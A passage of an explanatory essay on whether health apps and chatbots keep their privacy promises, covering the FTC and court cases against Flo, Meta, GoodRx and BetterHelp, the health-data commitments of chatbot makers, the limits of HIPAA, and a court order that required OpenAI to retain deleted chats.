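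If those promises reassured users, the reassurance was unwarranted. Chatbot companies now make similar promises about health conversations, and a 2025 court order showed that a company may be unable to keep such a promise even when it wants to.

### What Flo told its users

Flo predicts periods and ovulation from what its users enter. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Flo Health, Inc*, the FTC describes the app as "powered by artificial intelligence" and says users had downloaded it more than 100 million times since 2016.

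Flo's privacy policies made specific promises. From August 2017 to February 2019, Flo told users that it might share some personal data with companies that helped it run the app, but not "information regarding your marked cycles, pregnancy, symptoms, notes". From May 2018, the policies also named recipients. They said that the marketing firm AppsFlyer and the analytics firm Flurry would get some personal data "but never any data related to health". They also said that Facebook and Google would help Flo count installations and would normally collect only information that did not identify anyone, though Facebook might receive device identifiers.

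Users could find much of the information they might want about which data went to whom and why, but according to the FTC, that information was wrong.

The data left through software development kits, ready-made code that developers build into their apps. Flo used kits from Facebook, Google and others to record what users did in the app, and named each type of action. When a user entered the week of her pregnancy, the app recorded "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN". The kits sent these names, along with an identifier for the user's phone, to the companies that supplied the kits. Those companies could work out that the phone's owner was pregnant without seeing her diary.

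Facebook and Flurry began receiving this information in June 2016. AppsFlyer began receiving it in May 2018, the same month Flo started promising that AppsFlyer would never get any health data.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), from a later lawsuit, describes a survey that new users had to complete. The survey first asked whether the user wanted to get pregnant or just to track her cycle, then asked when her last period had started and what year she was born.

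Flo had also accepted the recipients' standard terms, several of which let the recipients use the data for their own purposes, including advertising in some cases. Facebook and AppsFlyer prohibited customers from sending them any health information, but Flo sent it anyway.

On 22 February 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had intercepted data the Flo app was sending to Facebook, including when a user was having her period and whether she intended to get pregnant. The report led Flo to stop sending health information to Facebook the next day.

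The FTC announced a proposed settlement with Flo in January 2021 and completed it on 22 June, according to its notice of the final order (FTC, 2021). Flo had to get users' consent before sharing their health information, tell affected users what it had disclosed, instruct recipients of the data to destroy it, and have an outsider review its privacy practices. The order included no fine, but each future violation could cost up to $43,792, according to the announcement of the proposal (FTC, 2021).

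### The users' case against Meta

Flo's users began suing in January 2021, and the combined case eventually covered five companies:

| Company | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AppsFlyer | Users dropped their claims |
| Flurry | Settled for $3.5 million |
| Google | Settled for $48 million |
| Flo | Settled during the trial for $8 million |
| Meta, which owns Facebook | Lost the jury trial |

The settlement amounts, which total $59.5 million, come from the official notice to class members in the Period Tracker Data Privacy Litigation. Judge James Donato said at the end of October 2026 that he would give the settlements final approval but cut the lawyers' fees, telling the lawyers they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets" (Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

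Meta was the only remaining defendant when the jury reached its verdict on 1 August 2025. After about three hours, the eight jurors unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications with the app without their consent, which broke a California wiretapping law. Meta had argued before the trial that there was no proof it obtained the data intentionally, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. Donato upheld the verdict in September 2025.

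The FTC had written in 2021 that Facebook did not know Flo's data included health information. This does not necessarily conflict with the verdict, because a company can intend to collect everything an app sends it without knowing that some of it is about pregnancy. But the evidence that persuaded Donato to let users sue as a group could, he wrote, show that Meta used the data commercially and tried to keep collecting it after Flo sought to remove the kit.

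The verdict could cost Meta far more than the others paid. The law carries a penalty of $5,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025). The users' lawyers told Donato that as many as 1.6 million people might claim (Bloomberg Law, *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users*, 2025). At one violation each, that would come to $8 billion. *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) gave a lower figure of up to $6 billion in August 2026, when the bill was still only a possibility. Meta has been preparing to appeal since at least September 2025, according to *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* (Grande, 2025).

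Neither the FTC nor the court had to establish whether Flo's promises had reduced anyone's privacy concern. Donato treated the users as a group partly because Flo had told them all the same thing, but that doesn't show what each woman read. The FTC alleged that many users trusted Flo partly because they believed it would follow its policies, but its complaint cites no survey. Many users must have skipped the policy, as people in the earlier interviews about health apps said they do. The false promise may not have lowered their concern, but it would have misled them if they had read it.

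### GoodRx and BetterHelp

GoodRx gives people coupons for prescription drugs, so it can learn what they take. In a case announced on 1 February 2023, the FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised since at least 2017 never to share personal health information with advertisers, but had sent details of users' medications and conditions to companies including Facebook and Google. In August 2019, GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook. Facebook matched these to its users' profiles so that GoodRx could show those people health advertisements.

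GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had dealt with the problem almost three years earlier. The FTC treated the sharing as a breach under its Health Breach Notification Rule and penalized GoodRx for not telling users about it. This was the agency's first enforcement of the rule. When the FTC completed the Flo order, it was still reviewing how the rule applied to health apps.

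BetterHelp matches people with therapists online. While new users filled in a questionnaire about matters such as depression and suicidal thoughts, BetterHelp assured them that their answers would stay private between them and their counsellor. In March 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had nevertheless given email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. The FTC also alleged that the company had uploaded the email addresses of nearly two million current and former clients to Facebook, partly to find similar people who might sign up.

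An email address on a list of therapy clients reveals that its owner has sought therapy, even though the address itself may not look like health information. A company could truthfully tell users that it shares "contact details with marketing partners" without most of them realizing that this reveals they have sought therapy.

BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million, which the FTC used for partial refunds, and the order became final in July 2023. The company did not admit wrongdoing. It said that its advertising was standard for the industry and that it had never shared what clients told their therapists.

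BetterHelp's assurance, like the Berlin fact sheets, reached people just as they were deciding whether to disclose something sensitive. The Berlin result is a reason to expect an assurance given at that moment to ease people's concern, and it would do so just as well if the company did not mean it.

According to the FTC, both companies also displayed a seal suggesting that they complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. To users, the seal would have looked like an outside check on the companies' privacy promises.

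### Why a false promise is as reassuring as a true one

Suppose two companies offer migraine apps, and both promise on the welcome screen that only the user and the support staff can see a user's diary. One company keeps the promise, but the other sends each entry to an advertising network. Because people read the same promise in both apps, an experiment would record the same fall in perceived risk and the same rise in sign-ups, even though people who read the second company's promise would have judged the risk more accurately before reading it.

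She cannot easily find out which app she has. The forecasts look the same, and the data leaves the phone without any visible sign. If she later sees an advertisement for migraine tablets, the cause could be the app, a web search or her pharmacy's loyalty card.

Adding detail to privacy notices does not solve this problem. Participants in the Italian experiment put more trust in notices with more detail, but a dishonest notice can be just as detailed as an honest one. Flo's dishonest notice, for example, was more detailed than most.

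Specific privacy promises are easier to check than vague ones. The FTC could compare "never any data related to health" with a record of what the app transmitted and show that they conflicted. It would have had more trouble disproving "we care about your privacy". A specific promise therefore deserves more trust, but only where somebody tests such promises and the company has something to lose from breaking them. The FTC's penalties gave companies little incentive to keep their promises. Flo paid the agency nothing, and it had shared data for more than two and a half years before a journalist checked.

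Some companies make false statements because they failed to check the facts rather than because they lied, but the effect on the user is the same. Serge Egelman, a computer scientist who testified for the users, told the jury that using other companies' kits is good practice, but that developers are supposed to spend a lot of time checking how the kits behave. The lawyer who writes a policy may not know that an engineer has put the word "pregnancy" into the name of an event. Inaccurate app store labels and the early claims about the German record's security may also have come from a failure to check.

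### Whether trust fell afterwards

The best evidence of how Flo's users reacted comes from the messages they sent the company. After the Wall Street Journal article, Flo received more than 300 complaints, according to the FTC. "I'm absolutely disgusted at this invasion of my most personal information," one user wrote. More than 100 people asked Flo to delete their data or accounts, or said they were deleting the app.

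That is about three complaints for every million downloads, but the low rate is weak evidence of how the other users felt, because few people write to a company when they are annoyed and those who delete an app rarely say so. Many users probably never heard the news. Meta and the other defendants wanted to argue that press coverage had alerted users to the data sharing, but Donato found they had made no effort to show that a meaningful share of users had seen the coverage.

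Flo is still widely used across the world, and in October 2026 Google announced a "multi-year partnership" with it, according to TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*. Google plans to build Flo into its Google Health app, which relies heavily on AI. The announcement came about two weeks before the hearing on the two companies' combined $56 million settlement with Flo's users.

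Continued use of a health app is poor evidence that its users trust it. A woman with six years of cycle records in Flo has a reason to stay even if she is angry. She may also have reasonably decided that the app became safer once the FTC ordered an outside review. Someone who downloaded Flo last year may never have heard of the FTC case.

App store reviews might show more. For *HARPT*, Kelly, Souders and colleagues (2025) collected 480,450 reviews of 67 patient portals and telehealth apps, written between 2011 and 2025, and used a language model to sort them by theme. About 13.5% were mainly about control over data and 1.4% about risks such as breaches. The first category includes praise, such as a review by a user delighted to be able to delete medical records, so these figures are not counts of complaints. Because the reviews cover many years, researchers could use them to look for a change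 after a scandal, but *HARPT* was meant as a resource for such studies and does not include one.

A better test would use the notices that regulators force companies to send. Flo had to tell affected users that it had disclosed their information. If it had sent the notice to a random half of them a month before the rest, the difference in deletions between the two groups during that month would have shown how the notice affected behaviour. A short questionnaire could have measured their concern.

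### What chatbot companies say about health data

People also take health questions to general-purpose chatbots. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. ChatGPT Health is a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health.

OpenAI promised in its launch announcement to store health conversations, files and connected data separately from a user's other chats. It said the product would have its own memory, so a diagnosis discussed there would not come up when the user later asked for a recipe. It also promised not to use these conversations to train its foundation models, the general models behind its products.

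These promises apply only to ChatGPT's health area. If someone describes a lump in an ordinary chat, OpenAI may use that chat for training unless they have turned this off. A user who has heard that "ChatGPT doesn't train on health data" could easily assume that the ordinary chat is excluded too.

A company that promises not to use conversations for training may still let people read them. OpenAI's general rules for ChatGPT let authorised staff and contractors look at chats for purposes such as investigating abuse, helping users and dealing with legal matters. Encryption does not prevent this, because the company's computers must decrypt a question to answer it.

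Anthropic made similar promises the same month, when it let paying subscribers in the United States connect their health records to its chatbot, Claude. It said that users had to opt in, could choose what to share and could disconnect at any time, and that it would not train models on their health data. Anthropic does train on ordinary consumer chats if users allow it, so there too, whether health information is used for training can depend on how it reached the chatbot.

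Asked about its work with Flo, Google said the sign-up process for its AI health coach "incorporates explicit consent". That would be an improvement on what Flo's users got between 2016 and 2019, but whether it leaves people better informed depends on what the consent screen tells them.

Specialised health chatbots often explain less. In *Can I Trust This Chatbot?* (2025), Ece Gumusel, Masooda Bashir and colleagues assessed the sign-up process, in-app privacy controls and privacy policies of 12 popular AI healthcare chatbot apps available in the United States. Half of the apps did not show a privacy policy during sign-up, and only two let users turn off data sharing at that point. Most of the policies did not address how the company protected data, and users had little control over their information once inside the app.

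The researchers examined what the apps offered and did not study how users responded. Still, an explanation could achieve only so much in these apps, because only two of the 12 let a user who learns about data sharing during sign-up and dislikes it refuse the sharing and keep using the app.

### Where HIPAA stops

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers that bill electronically, to health insurers, and to companies that handle patient data for them. Its coverage depends on who holds the information, so it can cover a blood test result in a hospital's computer but not the copy a patient uploads to a chatbot.

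ChatGPT Health is a consumer product, so HIPAA generally does not apply to it. OpenAI sells hospitals a different version and takes on HIPAA duties in those contracts. A doctor and her patient could ask the same question of closely related models from the same company and have different legal protection.

Users are unlikely to know this, since most people in the survey of telehealth app labels assumed that HIPAA applied. Someone who assumes this may think a chatbot company's promise is required by law, when it is often a voluntary commitment that the company can change.

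State medical privacy laws may not protect app users either. Flo's users also sued it under California's medical confidentiality law, but Judge Donato told their lawyers during the trial that they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of a patient, a healthcare provider or medical information. Flo settled before he had to rule, and the verdict against Meta was based on the wiretapping law instead.

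American users of these products have some protection, because the FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises, as it did against Flo. But this protection depends on the wording of the promise, so users have less of it when a company promises less. A careful explanation of a chatbot's data practices would tell users which rules come from the law and which come from the company.

### The order to keep deleted chats

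OpenAI tells users that it normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but for several months in 2025 it was not allowed to do so.

The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats users had deleted might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order affected people using the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as many businesses that built products on OpenAI's models. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, and business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI kept no data.

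OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI resumed its normal deletion schedule. It still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order. OpenAI said it stored this data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

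The order was not about health, but it did not exempt health conversations. Suppose a woman asked ChatGPT about a possible miscarriage in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening. The delete button would have given her perceived control by removing the chat from her screen, but a copy would have stayed on OpenAI's servers.

This case differs from Flo's because OpenAI fought the order, and its terms had always allowed it to keep data when the law required. Users who read the terms would have found that exception, but they could hardly have guessed that a newspaper's copyright claim would trigger it. The promise accurately described what OpenAI intended to do but was a poor guide to what would happen.

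In January 2026, Stein upheld a separate order that required OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The remaining details in a conversation about an illness could still identify someone.

Separate storage and a ban on training would not by themselves protect ChatGPT Health from a similar order. An honest notice could say, "A court can require us to keep chats you have deleted, and to hand them over." Nobody seems to have tested how this sentence would affect people's willingness to ask about their health. A company could protect users better by storing less, since a court cannot order it to preserve conversations it never kept.

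### Whether ChatGPT users would share their health information

In *Tapping into Key Drivers*, Kelly, White and colleagues (2025) asked 216 adults in Australia who had used ChatGPT how likely they were to upload health information to it. The survey ran from August 2023 to March 2024, well before ChatGPT Health existed.

Each participant read four short scenarios, in random order. Two involved uploading a physical health report to find out about options for recovery, and two involved describing a mental health problem to understand it better. In one scenario of each pair, the information included identifying details such as a name and age, and in the other it did not. Participants rated their likelihood of uploading from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely):

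| Scenario | Average likelihood |
|---|---|
| Without identifying details | 3.45 |
| With identifying details | 2.59 |
| Physical health | 3.20 |
| Mental health | 2.84 |

Identifying details made more difference than the type of illness, and both differences were too large to be plausibly due to chance. Even the highest average was below the middle of the scale. More than 80% of participants said they had another source of advice they would use instead, most often a GP, or a friend, partner or relative.

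Before presenting the scenarios, the researchers told all participants that ChatGPT "collects and stores the information to train future versions of this technology". This short explanation of data practices may have lowered the ratings, but the study cannot show whether it did because every participant received it. The explanation also omitted that, since April 2023, users had been able to stop OpenAI from training on their chats. Telling a random half of the participants about that setting would have been a simple test of whether a reassuring fact makes people more willing to share.

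The researchers see their results as evidence against the privacy paradox, because participants said they would protect themselves by withholding identifying details. But the study measured only these stated intentions, so it could not test for the paradox. Someone who rates an upload as unlikely in a survey may still paste in a whole hospital letter, including their name, when they are frightened.

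The ratings for mental health are also hard to interpret because the researchers did not ask about privacy concern directly. Participants may have worried more about a leak or doubted that a chatbot could help, and ten said they would rather speak to a psychologist. The difference between the versions with and without identifying details is better evidence of caution about privacy, because ChatGPT does not need a person's name to explain an injury. Even so, people who saw both versions in a row could probably tell what the researchers were comparing.

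The participants' average age was 27, three quarters were women, and many were first-year psychology students taking part for course credit. All lived in a country with universal healthcare, where a GP is a realistic alternative to a chatbot. The researchers did not ask whether anyone was ill. A person with worrying symptoms and no affordable doctor has more to gain from an answer, and in the privacy calculus that benefit could outweigh a risk she takes seriously. Uploading her records to ChatGPT Health would therefore not show that she believed what OpenAI told her about them.
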